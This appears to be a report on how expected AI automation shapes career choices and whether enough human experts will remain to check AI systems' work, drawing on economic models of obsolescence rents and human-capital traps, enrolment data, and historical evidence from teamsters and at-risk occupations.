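# Expected automation, career choice and the future supply of experts who can check AI

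## The question and the terms it uses

Anticipatory skill disinvestment is the choice not to acquire, teach or pay for a skill because one expects automation to take away its value, before it has done so. Economists have mainly studied who enters an occupation and who stays away. The people who learn a field in depth are mostly also the people who can tell whether an AI system's work in that field is right, so if fewer people learn the field now, there might be too few able to check AI systems' work later.

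A student considering radiology who enters a US medical school in autumn 2026 faces this choice. Radiologists interpret X-rays, CT and MRI scans and other medical images. Medical school takes four years. Specialist training then takes five, according to the American Medical Association's *Radiology-Diagnostic*, and most trainees add a one-year fellowship, so the student would start independent practice in about 2036.

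Forecasts are a poor guide here. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists. A decade later Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reported that the San Francisco Bay Area was short 600 imaging technologists. (Technologists run the scanners and do not interpret the images, so this shortage is related to the one Hinton's advice would have produced, but not quite the same.) But Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, reported that Vara, a Berlin company, had won EU clearance for software that closes some breast-screening cases without a radiologist. The clearance covers only examinations that the software classes as clearly normal, and only in organised screening; every other image still goes to at least one radiologist. The company's headline study tested a different mode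 of the product. Still, Vara says around 97% of screening images turn out normal, so a student might conclude that software could take over much of the work of reading them.

The worry is not limited to radiology. In November 2026, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, with uneven gaps. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. In an earlier round in October, the top two models averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). People whose training ends in the 2030s have to guess how much AI will improve over another decade.

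### Disinvestment, displacement, deskilling

Students can decline to learn a skill, but teachers can also decline to teach it, and employers can decline to pay for it. Postal (2026), in *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room*, retells a story from social media about a senior radiologist who opposed taking new residents because they would be unable to compete with AI by the time they graduated. Most of the radiologists who replied laughed it off, and Postal adds that many suspect such posts come from trolls or bots. The story illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence of how common it is.

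Displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks to automation that employers have already adopted. *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI is cutting roughly 11,000 US jobs a month. A programmer who loses one of those jobs is displaced, but the term doesn't cover a school-leaver who hears about the loss and chooses nursing, even though the loss may well have caused that choice.

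Deskilling is the decline of a skill in people who already have it, because they practise it less. The usual example comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of experienced doctors whose clinics had started using AI routinely. In procedures done without AI, the share in which these doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% after it. The result is contested because only nineteen doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the secondary measures did not fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

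Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, uses the term "never-skilling" for a related problem, in which trainees may never develop their own judgement because AI does the difficult parts of interpretation from the first day. Never-skilling would lower the quality of new experts without changing their number, so it would not show up in enrolment counts.

Finally, enrolment can fall in every subject for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a small cohort of eighteen-year-olds or more expensive student loans. Translation courses then shrink along with the rest. Researchers therefore compare subjects with high and low AI exposure. This score measures how far AI could do or assist with the tasks of an occupation, not how many jobs have been lost.

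Employers can cut training places while still expecting to need trained specialists. A firm may find that AI does a junior's tasks more cheaply and hope to hire senior staff from other firms. This report calls that pipeline erosion. It can empty a profession just as students' fears can, but a remedy aimed at those fears would not address it.

### What expert overseers do

An expert overseer is someone who knows a field well enough to judge whether an AI system's work in that field is right and fit for use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight more broadly, as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its processes, outputs or context of use create risks. Software developers and compliance officers do some of this work, and the part done by experts in the field begins before a system exists.

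Experts label the data used to train AI systems. For example, a radiologist outlines the tumours on a set of scans, or a translator marks the better of two translations. Developers train the system to reproduce these judgements, so it learns the experts' mistakes too. Experts also grade finished systems. In *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), clinicians graded the answers of seven leading AI systems on 32 real patient cases (224 evaluations) against each patient's documented clinical course. Every case had a feature known to defeat reasoning from familiar patterns. One conclusion was that the models stop reading an image at the first finding, an error that only someone who knows there is a second finding would notice.

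Once a system is in use, experts review single decisions, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report before it reaches the patient's file. They also carry out audits. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans, front-line doctors act on its flags, and a senior radiologist checks the resulting decisions for errors. Whether such a check catches anything depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Better software can help make errors more detectable and interventions more effective. The overseer's capability is part of what this report calls verification capacity, which is the ability of people in an organisation or society to detect specified errors in AI output, including when automated checks are missing.

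The newest task, judging disputes between AI systems, comes from research on scalable oversight, which develops methods for people to supervise AI on work they could not reliably judge unaided, usually with help from other AI. For example, if an AI system writes a program of 40,000 lines, no engineer can read it properly in an afternoon. But a second system can search it and list possible faults, and the engineer can check each one in a few minutes. In a method called debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, each trained to expose the other's mistakes, and a person picks the better case. With both methods, the person judges whether particular objections are sound instead of whether the whole work is right. Experiments on overseers have begun to measure how much the person needs to know to do this.

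### How long it takes to make one

The American College of Radiology's *What Is a Radiologist?* gives at least 13 years of training for a radiologist, which must include four years of college before medical school. Rules fix most of that length, but custom largely determines how long training takes in the other professions, and the figures below are rough.

| Profession | Usual route | Years after leaving school | Ready, if starting in 2026 |
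|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist (US) | College, medical school, clinical year, four-year residency, usually a fellowship | 13–15 | 2039–2041 |
| Conference interpreter | First degree, then a master's in interpreting | 4–6 | 2030–2032 |
| Specialist translator | First degree, often a master's, then some years in a subject such as patents or medicine | 6–9 | 2032–2035 |
| Senior software engineer | First degree, then five to eight years of work | 8–12 | 2034–2038 |

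The training pipeline is the sequence of courses, junior jobs and supervised practice that turns a novice into an expert. It differs a good deal between these professions. Radiologists learn in posts that exist for training, while software engineers become senior mostly through ordinary paid work. Employers can therefore reduce the future supply of senior engineers by hiring fewer juniors, even if no one decides to train fewer seniors.

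### The argument in four claims

The worry about a future shortage of overseers rests on four claims:

1. People respond to expected automation by avoiding the skills they think it will reach.
2. Their response reduces the number or the quality of experts.
3. The oversight of AI needs those experts.
4. Nothing else replaces them in time.

All four have to hold, at least in part, and any one could fail even if the others hold. Expected automation may deter students without reducing the number of graduates, because a programme with far more applicants than places can lose a tenth of its applicants and still fill every place, though perhaps with different people. Pay may rise and draw people back. Oversight may need few experts, or people with shorter and narrower training. Wu expresses the opposite intuition, that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to recognise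 when the machine is wrong, but this argument comes from one profession and needs testing. AI checkers, retrained workers or specialists from abroad might also fill a gap before it does harm.

The effect on patients and students also depends on how far the expectation comes true. If by 2036 AI reads scans and checks its own readings better than any person can, neither the students who avoided radiology nor the patients will have lost anything. If AI stalls, hospitals will face an ordinary shortage of radiologists, which higher pay will slowly fix. The troublesome case is between these two. AI might do nearly all the routine reading, so that the work supports far fewer careers, while catching its rare errors still requires someone who has read many thousands of scans. The students would then have judged the job market correctly, but there would still be too few people to do the checking.

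### Telling a reaction to the future from a reaction to the present

Most of the evidence on the first claim suffers from one difficulty. Write the change in the number of people entering a field as

ΔE = a·ΔN + b·ΔF

where ΔN is the change in the field's pay and openings now, ΔF is the change in what people expect automation to do to them later, and a and b measure how strongly entrants react to each. Anticipatory skill disinvestment is the term b·ΔF. Enrolment records give ΔE. If N and F worsen in the same year, those records alone cannot divide the fall between them, and N and F do tend to move together, since people form their view of a profession's future largely by looking at its present.

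According to Lichtenberg, Goldman Sachs found that US enrolment in computer science and in computer programming each fell by more than 10% in the 2025–26 academic year, and that before 2024–25 enrolment showed no such shift away from subjects at risk from AI. Students may have left computing because they expected AI to automate the work, or because they saw recent graduates struggling to find jobs. The bank's economist Pierfrancesco Mei noted that students ordinarily move towards fields where jobs and pay have recently grown. Unemployment among recent US graduates has risen relative to the general rate since 2024. *Passion vs. paycheck* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) describes loan costs, a weaker job market and fear of AI all affecting the choice of degree at once.

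Historical pay records should help distinguish the two reactions. When demand for a trade falls, entry and wages fall together, but when demand holds and fear keeps newcomers away, employers have to pay more to fill their posts. Economists call the extra pay an obsolescence rent. The model behind it also predicts an ageing workforce, since a person of 55 can expect to retire before the machines arrive. NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, applies these tests to American truck drivers, whom self-driving vehicles may one day replace. In 2021 the industry's association reported a historic shortage of drivers, sharply higher pay and a high average age, and in mid-2022 drivers' wages were near their peak relative to similar occupations. Fear of obsolescence would produce this pattern, but the pandemic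 could have produced it too, and the digest concludes that it is too soon to tell.

Surveys avoid the problem by asking people for their reasons, but they rely on what people say. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), students on average leaned towards agreeing that AI made them anxious about their careers (4.54 on a seven-point scale) but disagreed that they had decided against courses because of it (2.61). Worry is therefore a weak guide to behaviour. However, the survey probably understates avoidance because it did not include people whom AI had put off computing altogether.

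Experiments come closest to isolating the effect of expectation. In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between hypothetical options, such as two careers whose pay, training time and risk of automation vary at random, and their choices show how much each feature matters to them. An information experiment tells only some participants about automation risk. Both groups face the same job market, so a difference between them comes from the information. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) used this design with white-collar workers. The information raised the share contemplating a career move by 12.6% from a base of 10.96%, or about 1.4 percentage points. This effect of expectation is real but small. It also concerns the plans of people with established careers, and an eighteen-year-old who has not yet invested in a field would lose far less by leaving it.

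The effect of expected automation on career choice is easier to separate from the effect of the current job market in some professions than in others. Radiologists are in demand, so if medical students turn away from radiology, the current job market is an unlikely reason. In programming, fear of AI and a poor market for juniors arrived at nearly the same time. Translators had already lost work to machines before the latest models appeared, so a response to expectation alone is hardest to identify in translation.

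## What economic theory predicts when a skill may become obsolete

Training for an occupation is a bet on its pay over a whole career, so a threat to pay in later years affects the decision to train. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models this decision with only two periods of working life. The obsolescence rent comes from this model, which can be solved by hand.

### A threatened occupation in two periods

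In the model the same number of people are born each period, and each works for two periods, first young and then old. (One period is therefore something like twenty years.) They choose an occupation when young and, in the simplest version, cannot leave it. Young and old do the job equally well, so pay depends only on how many people do it, and it falls as their number rises. People differ in how much they dislike the job. A young person enters if

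(wₜ − ϑ) + δ(E[wₜ₊₁] − ϑ) > 0

where wₜ is the occupation's pay now, E[wₜ₊₁] is the pay the person expects on average in the second period, and ϑ is that person's distaste for the job, per period and in the same units as pay. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight people put on the second period. The best alternative job counts as zero. So people enter when their distaste is below the average pay over the career, with the second half weighted by δ.

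The occupation passes through three stages. In the first, everyone expects demand for the work to stay as it is. In the second, which the paper calls "anticipatory dread", demand is unchanged, but everyone believes that in each period the technology has a chance λ of arriving and permanently cutting demand. The third stage, the aftermath, begins when the technology arrives. Pay rises in the second stage because the risk of lower future demand deters some people from entering the occupation. With fewer workers and unchanged demand, employers bid pay up until it compensates the last person they need for the risk.

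A numerical example shows how large these effects are. Each generation has size 1, pay is 1 − n/2 when n people do the job, and the technology halves that pay. Distaste is uniform between 0 and 1, δ is 0.9 and λ is 0.5. The share of young people who enter then equals average career pay. Without a threat, y young and y old workers make pay 1 − y, so y = 1 − y and half of each generation enters. In the aftermath, y = (1 − y)/2, so a third enters. In the middle stage, entrants must also forecast what they would earn if the technology arrived while they were stuck in the job, which is 0.302. They earn 0.527 when young and expect 0.414 on average when old. The weighted average is 0.473, so that share of young people enters.

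| Stage | Young entrants | All workers | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Threat | 0.473 | 0.947 | 0.527 |
| Period in which the technology arrives | 0.318 | 0.792 | 0.302 |
| Aftermath, once settled | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The obsolescence rent here is 0.027, or about 5% of pay. Entry also falls by only about 5%, which is surprisingly little given an even chance that demand will halve. If pay had stayed at 0.50, entry would have dropped to about 0.45, so the rise in pay offsets roughly two-fifths of the fall in entry that the threat would otherwise cause. Pay is lowest just after the technology arrives, because the older workers cannot leave, and recovers as they retire.

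Comparing the years just before a technology arrives with the years after understates the job loss and overstates the pay loss. In the example, employment falls by 0.280 from the threat stage to the aftermath, but by 0.333 from the original level, because some of the job loss had already happened by the threat stage. Pay falls by 0.194 from the threat stage, but by only 0.167 from the original level, because pay in the threat stage included compensation for risk.

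### Who enters when the young stay away

When nobody can change jobs, each settled stage has as many young workers as old ones, so the simplest version doesn't explain why an occupation's workforce would stay older. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore give each person a probability π of being free to switch occupation on becoming old, after seeing whether the technology has arrived. An older person who is free to move compares only today's pay with today's distaste for the job, while a young person must also consider the risk of getting stuck in it. At the same pay, the job therefore attracts more of the old than of the young.

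If half of the older workers can switch occupations, the example gives 0.481 young workers, 0.496 old workers and pay of 0.511. If four in five can switch, there are 0.501 old workers, slightly more than before anyone saw a threat. This increase in older workers is the model's most distinctive prediction. Any declining trade ages as young people avoid it and older workers stay because their skills are worth little elsewhere, but that does not explain why older people would *join*. The paper looks for such late entrants among teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons.

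At π = 1 nobody can get stuck, so the threat has no effect. The model therefore predicts a larger response where training is long and useful only in one job. A radiologist with thirteen years of training has more to lose than a programmer, who can take much of the skill into other work. However, the model has no training period for late entrants. A fifty-year-old can learn to drive a truck in a few weeks but cannot become a radiologist in time to earn the obsolescence rent. In medicine, the rent could therefore add older workers only by persuading existing specialists to retire later.

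### When people avoid uncertainty itself

Cavounidis and colleagues assume that people care only about average pay. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, drops that assumption and asks what happens when students dislike not knowing. In that model a student values a career j at

Ωⱼ = E[wⱼ] − (ρ/2)·Var(wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the logarithm of future pay, Var(wⱼ) is its variance, and ρ measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. Ωⱼ is the certain pay that the student would accept in exchange for the gamble. Two careers with the same expected pay can therefore attract quite different numbers of people, and AI can drive students from a field even if they expect it to do the field no harm on average.

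Palazzo's formulas also imply that higher pay only partly compensates for uncertainty. Suppose AI adds enough uncertainty to a career employing 5% of workers that students value it as if it paid 10% less. With the paper's parameter values, employment in that career falls by about 6% and expected pay rises by about 2%. The rise in pay offsets only a fifth of the markdown, and the people who still enter are those who like the work most. Conversely, if AI raises demand for a small, safe occupation by 10%, more people enter it, which limits the rise in expected pay to about 8%.

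Palazzo then applied the model to fourteen training paths in the United States, inferring the expected effect of AI on each path from the change in official ten-year employment projections between 2021 and 2024. Architecture has the greatest uncertainty, and its employment in the model falls by 4% even though its projections improved. Expected pay changes by no more than 6% on any path.

These numbers depend on two weak inputs, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The first is uncertainty, which Palazzo measures by halving and squaring the gap between the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do and the share it already does. A wide gap may only mean that firms adopt slowly, and the calculation doesn't include what students believe. The second is the average risk markdown, which Palazzo sets at 10% instead of estimating, with 5% and 15% as alternatives. At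 15%, the largest fall in employment is 7%.

Cavounidis and colleagues argue that rising pay in an occupation can be a sign that workers are pessimistic about its future. If Palazzo is right, pay could also rise because workers are uncertain about that future, even if they don't expect a decline. The cause makes little difference to the supply of experts, but it matters for the remedy, because better information could reduce uncertainty but not well-founded pessimism.

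### When machines take the junior work

In both of these models, people fear that the expert's skill will lose its value. AI may instead take over the work through which juniors acquire that skill, which may also lead to fewer experts. This differs from anticipatory skill disinvestment as this report defines it, because the automation is already in use and the expert's skill stays as valuable as before.

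In *Immiserizing Automation*, a paper from the Barcelona research centre CREI, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) model an economy with two kinds of career. In one, people do junior tasks when young and senior tasks when old, and only former juniors can do senior tasks. In the other, experience doesn't matter and pay is flat. The researchers then add machines that can do junior tasks at a given cost.

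In the paper's illustration, senior work earns two-thirds of the value the experienced career produces. Without machines, a worker of standard ability earns 0.333 as a junior and 0.667 as a senior. If a machine can do junior work for 0.300, a saving of 10%, junior pay falls to 0.300, since no firm will pay more than the machine costs. Senior pay rises to 0.703, because firms use more of the cheaper junior input and this makes each senior more productive. Lifetime earnings rise slightly, from 1.000 to 1.003, but more of them come later. If interest rates make income in the second half of a career worth half as much as income in the first half, the career's present value falls from 0.667 to 0.651, and some people will choose the flat career instead.

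That choice lowers total output when the machine saves little. People on the margin produce more over a lifetime in the experienced career than in the flat one, since they accept the wait only for higher total pay. When they leave, that extra output is lost, and a machine barely cheaper than a junior doesn't save enough to make up for it. Large savings reverse the result. On the assumptions above, and with interest rates fixed, the experienced career becomes more attractive than it was originally once machines undercut juniors by about 62%. Total output recovers at a smaller saving, because the people who stay in such careers produce more. If machines take over senior tasks instead, more of the career's pay comes early and it gains entrants.

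Output rises just after firms adopt the machines, because the economy still has all the senior workers who trained under the old system. It falls only when the smaller generation behind them takes over, so good productivity figures in the first years after adoption are weak evidence about the later supply of experts.

Asriyan and colleagues also fitted a version of the model to industrial robots in the United States, which they estimate could do 21% of junior tasks but only 6% of senior ones. At cost savings of 30%, output in the model rises by about 2.6%, compared with 3.5% if workers ignored the timing of their pay. In census data from 1970 to 2020, industries where robots mainly threatened younger workers' jobs lost more employment than others with the same overall exposure to robots. A one standard deviation increase in this tilt toward younger workers' jobs was associated with about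 10% lower employment, and the average age in those industries also rose. This pattern fits the model, but it could arise because young people avoided these industries or because the industries stopped hiring them.

Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute in Chicago, concentrate on learning itself. In their model a worker's skill grows at the rate

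φ = k(f − τ*)

where f is the whole range of tasks in the economy, τ* is the part that machines do, and k is how much people learn from the rest. Skilled workers eventually become managers, who create new tasks. Cheaper technology therefore has two opposite effects on learning. It raises τ* by taking over existing tasks, and it raises f by helping managers create new ones.

When people learn a great deal on the job, the model has two steady states for the same technology at the same price. In the better one, workers spend a long time learning, become skilled managers and create many new tasks for the next generation to learn from. In the worse one, machines do most of the work, juniors learn little and managers create few tasks. Cheaper technology increases learning in the better state but reduces it in the worse one until learning stops altogether, which the paper calls a human-capital trap.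 When learning on the job is weaker, the economy often has only one steady state. When it is very strong, there may be none, because workers would always rather keep learning than become managers.

Senior posts stay filled in the trap. In the paper's numerical example, workers in the worse state become managers almost at once, with barely more skill than on their first day. A count of job titles would not show this, just as enrolment figures would not show never-skilling among radiologists. Firms' profits are also nearly the same in both states, so employers would have little reason to notice. However, Afrouzi and colleagues assigned the example's parameters instead of estimating them, so the example shows that a trap is possible, but not that any real economy is near one.

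### Do students look that far ahead?

All four of these models assume that young people consider what they will earn decades from now. An older theory holds that they consider only current pay. In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, Freeman (1976) applied this theory to the American market for engineers between 1948 and 1972.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 to explain the cycle. Demand for engineers jumps, but a degree takes four years, so at first only pay can change. Employers complain of a shortage. School-leavers see the high salaries and enrol in large numbers, and four years later they graduate together. Pay drops and people talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, and four years later engineers are scarce again. On a supply and demand graph,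 the path winds around the balance point like a cobweb.

Unlike the people in the obsolescence-rent model, short-sighted students would keep enrolling as long as pay held up, so the threat of a new technology would produce no rent and no early shortage. They would react only after the technology arrived and pay collapsed, and they might then overreact. So the first claim in this report's argument, that people avoid skills they expect machines to take over, holds only if students are at least partly forward-looking.

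Engineering students seem to look ahead when deciding whether to enter the field. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* describes a model by Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen in which pay depends on demand and on the number of engineers. That number is last year's total, minus those who leave, plus new entrants. Entry depends on expected career earnings, the appeal of other professions and the previous year's entry. Ryoo and Rosen tried several versions of how students form their expectations, with students who look at future pay, past pay, both, or only current pay. They concluded that expectations are forward-looking. For example, fewer new students enrol when engineering schools are already full, as one would expect if students foresee a crowded market at graduation.

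Ryoo and Rosen (2004) are more cautious in the published version, *The Engineering Labor Market*, writing that students use "some forward-looking elements" and that a model built on this fits the data reasonably well. Other work suggests that such data cannot easily show how far ahead students look. For teachers, *Cobweb versus rational expectations models* found that the short-sighted model fits almost as well as the far-sighted one, even though large changes in demand were predictable and the two models gave strikingly different results in simulation. Cycles in enrolment don't prove short-sightedness either, since *Cyclical Occupational Choice in a Model with Rational Wage Expectations* derives them from a model in which students forecast pay correctly and can change occupation freely.

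Students can also predict crowding in a field four years ahead much more easily than they can predict what AI will do in fifteen. The National Academies note that turning points in demand are hard to forecast and show up in the data only years later. Students probably react to the crowding they can predict, while their reaction to AI probably depends on guesses that may be badly wrong in either direction. Such errors are more serious when training is long. In engineering, a mistaken wave of enrolment corrects itself after four years, and immigration can fill a gap within about one. In radiology, a school-leaver who responds to a shortage in 2026 qualifies around 2040.

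### Higher pay attracts entrants and machines

If fear keeps people out of a profession, pay should rise and bring some of them back. People respond strongly to pay. Freeman, in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, reviewed a range of estimates and put the elasticity of supply to specific professions at about 2 to 3, which means that 10% higher pay attracts 20–30% more people. The number of experts still changes slowly. If careers last forty years, each year's entrants are about a fortieth of the profession, so 20–30% more entrants add less than 1% a year to its size. Responsiveness to pay also makes people quicker to stay away when they expect pay to fall, so it does not guarantee a smaller shortage.

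The mechanism works only where pay can adjust. Employers who cannot or will not raise it may redesign the job or, as the National Academies point out, hire less qualified people and then have more errors to correct. Hiring less qualified people would be a poor way to fill vacancies in a profession that checks the work of machines.

Higher pay also gives employers a reason to automate. In the model of Afrouzi and colleagues, firms hand over tasks up to the point

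τ* = (1/ε)·ln(w/q)

where w is workers' pay, q is the price of the technology, and ε measures how quickly machines get worse as tasks become less suited to them. When w rises, τ* rises. If this response is strong enough, fear of automation could help to bring automation about: people avoid the skill, pay rises, firms buy machines, and the people who stayed away turn out to have been right.

Cavounidis and colleagues treat the chance of the shock, λ, as fixed. Suppose instead that, in the two-period example, each 1% rise in pay adds 2.5 percentage points to that chance, starting from 50%. The loop between pay and the chance of the shock then settles, with the chance at about 69%, entry down from 0.473 to 0.462, and pay up from 0.527 to 0.538. For the loop to keep growing instead, each 1% of extra pay would have to add about eight points, which seems too much for a technology whose arrival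 depends mostly on research. The answer may differ where a working product already exists and only its price deters buyers, as in much of translation.

Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy* reports that Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in economics, gave this warning in a New York Times essay. Whether theory supports it depends on the model. In Cavounidis and colleagues' model, fear raises pay and reduces entry but does not affect when the technology arrives, so people who ignore a false alarm end up better paid. Afrouzi and colleagues' model comes closest to a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the same technology at the same price can support either a skilled or an unskilled workforce. But the paper does not explain how an economy would move from one state to the other, and its model does not include newspaper predictions.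 These models therefore do not establish a strong version of the claim, though ordinary economics does imply a weaker one, in which fear speeds up automation somewhat by making workers expensive.

A shortage of experts might also slow automation. Developers need experts to label data and find a system's mistakes, so a profession that people stop entering may become harder to automate well. None of these models includes that effect.

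### When private choices leave too few experts

If a skill is about to lose its value, society gains when young people learn something else, so a fall in the number of experts does not by itself show that anyone has chosen badly. The outcome in Asriyan and colleagues' model is Pareto efficient, which means that no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off. This is true even though long-run output falls and later generations in experienced careers do worse than their predecessors. The people who gain are those who are already senior when the machines arrive. They receive the higher senior pay without ever having worked for the lower junior pay, and a policy that preserved junior jobs would take away some of that gain.

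Afrouzi and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they make a different assumption about who benefits from training. In their model, skills are useful throughout an industry, so a firm that automates a junior task keeps all the savings, while much of the loss falls on other firms that would later have hired people trained by doing that task. A single junior cannot prevent this by accepting lower pay, because one person's wage is too small to change the firm's decision. Firms therefore automate too much and create too few new tasks. In the model, the remedy is to tax the profits from automating and subsidize the creation of new tasks at the same rate. A general tax on the technology could backfire because managers also use it to create tasks.

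Juniors might solve part of the problem by paying for their own training, but wage floors and limits on borrowing can prevent this. Afrouzi and colleagues summarise a 2025 model by Ide in which novices cannot compensate experts enough for teaching them, because novices cannot borrow and their pay cannot fall below some minimum. Firms then automate more than is good for society, even when the training would have been worth its cost. Asriyan and colleagues find that limits on borrowing make slow-starting careers less attractive but also lower interest rates, which helps anyone waiting for senior pay. The net effect can be positive or negative.

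None of these models includes experts who check machines, although some later models of checking capacity do. In all the earlier models, an expert's value is what employers will pay for that person's output. But when a radiologist catches an AI system's error, much of the benefit goes to the patient, and a hospital that bears only part of the harm from a missed tumour will pay too little for the ability to find it. Pay would then be too low to attract enough overseers, even if the market otherwise worked perfectly. Strict liability for such errors would narrow the gap, because the hospital would have to pay for the patient's loss.

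This also limits how far a warning by Ryoo and Rosen applies. They conclude that subsidies to train people ahead of demand are misplaced unless governments can forecast the market better than students can. For engineers in general the objection is strong, since governments have no obvious advantage in guessing what AI will do by 2040. But a subsidy for people who can check AI systems could be justified without a better forecast, by the benefit their work brings to people who do not pay for it, if someone can show how large that benefit is.

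## What happened in earlier occupations under threat

Cavounidis and colleagues searched historical records for the higher pay and late entrants that their model predicts, starting with teamsters. They are a good test because people could see the motor truck coming years before it replaced much of teamsters' work.

### Teamsters and the motor truck

The test depends on dating the threat correctly. The first commercial truck was sold in 1897, but by 1910 Americans had registered only about 10,000 trucks, against nearly 460,000 cars. Cavounidis and colleagues searched *Scientific American* and found six articles on recognisable motor trucks from 1901 to 1910, then more than ninety from the next decade. Even in 1913, according to a calculation in one of these articles, horses could haul common loads further per dollar than a petrol truck could. The First World War sped up the adoption of trucks.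 Armies bought them by the thousand and sold many to civilians afterwards, and registrations rose by almost 300,000 between 1918 and 1919. The researchers therefore date the period of dread to about 1910–1919 and the arrival of the shock to about 1919.

Census officials did not classify teamsters consistently, so the researchers recounted them from the job descriptions that people had given.

| Year | Teamsters, recount | Teamsters, official count | Share of employed men (recount) | Registered trucks |
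|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 407,747 | 361,308 | 1.75% | Very few |
| 1910 | 421,983 | 443,735 | 1.38% | About 10,000 |
| 1920 | 350,657 | 419,450 | 1.07% | Just over 1 million |
| 1930 | 177,815 | 111,178 | 0.47% | About 3.5 million (1929) |

In the recount, the number of teamsters fell by 17% in the 1910s and by half in the 1920s. The official figures are 5% and 73%, so the size of the early fall is quite uncertain. Teamsters' share of employed men had also dropped between 1900 and 1910, when there were hardly any trucks, so the trade was probably declining for other reasons too.

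The evidence on age is stronger. The researchers used records that link the same man across two censuses. For each age, they calculated the share of men with some other job at the first census who were teamsters ten years later, and compared it with the share for the same age group in 1900–1910. Men who were 30 in 1920 had become teamsters at about 66% of the earlier rate. The figure rose with age, and exceeded 100% for the oldest men. Retention followed a similar pattern, at about 80% of the earlier rate for 30-year-olds and above 100% for the oldest.

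Falling demand alone cannot explain the late entrants. A man in his sixties who took up the trade had no investment in it to protect, and falling demand would have made the job less attractive to him too. But he might join if the pay was good and he expected to retire before the trucks came. Kevin Lang, one of the paper's authors, described an older worker today reasoning this way about truck driving, in a radio interview that GBH (2024) carried. In the 1920s, by contrast, after trucks had cut demand, entry fell below its 1900–1910 rate at every age.

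The researchers tested whether older men were changing jobs more in general by running the same calculation for general labourers, the largest group that teamsters came from and went to outside farming. They found only a slight tilt towards older entrants. The car may also have pushed older carriage and hack drivers into the trade, but too few to produce the pattern. The number of these drivers fell from 35,000 to 10,000 in the 1910s, and the ones who became teamsters were disproportionately old, but they made up less than 1% of all new teamsters.

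Pay moved in the predicted direction, but the evidence is thinner: union pay scales from five cities, with no figures for 1901–1912. Teamsters' pay in 1919 was 8.1% above its 1913–1916 level, relative to similar trades in the same cities, and then fell by 19.8% in a single year. The rise was only marginally significant. It also began in 1917, rather late for a fear that supposedly started around 1910, though the researchers argue that the threat grew through the decade. The war is an obvious alternative explanation, since it created goods to haul and took young men out of the labour market. The researchers point out that railway freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, which is evidence against a surge in goods to haul but does little to rule out a shortage of young men.

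An earlier version of the paper, which NBER summarised, also covered dressmakers and milliners, whose trades shrank when department stores began to sell ready-made clothes. The proportion of young women in these trades fell between 1900 and 1910, before employment halved in the 1910s. This timing is consistent with young women avoiding the trades because they feared competition from ready-made clothes, but without matching pay data it is hard to separate that fear from the first effects of the competition itself.

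### Occupations that experts rated as at risk

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published estimates of the probability that computers would displace each of 702 American occupations by 2030. Cavounidis and colleagues used these estimates to measure threat and followed 301 large occupations from 2005 to 2019. Some were already in decline, so the researchers also separately analyzed 152 that had grown until 2013 and had not lost more than 18% of their workers since. For those 152, the table compares an occupation that Frey and Osborne gave a 100% probability of displacement with one they gave 0%.

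| Difference per year | 2005–2019 | 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −2.0% | −2.0% |
| Weekly earnings | +0.2% | +0.7% |
| Average age of workers | +0.05 years | +0.09 years |

After the full fourteen years, employment in the threatened occupation is about 25% lower, pay is about 3% higher and the average worker is nine months older. Most pairs of occupations differ much less in risk, so these gaps would be smaller between them.

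Employment fell while pay rose, which suggests that workers were staying away. But the rise in pay seems too small for reluctance to explain the whole fall in employment. In Palazzo's model, a 6% fall in employment went with a 2% rise in pay, and at that rate a fall of a quarter would come with a pay rise of about 10%. Demand for workers was probably falling as well. The figures for 2013–2019 are much closer to the ratio in Palazzo's model.

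Pay also rose partly because the workers left in these jobs were older, and older workers usually earn more. In data on individual workers, adjusting for age, education and other characteristics cut the full-period effect on pay from 0.32% to 0.14% a year, which was no longer statistically significant. The effect for 2013–2019 was still 0.91% a year after the same adjustment, and 0.62% after also adjusting for hours worked.

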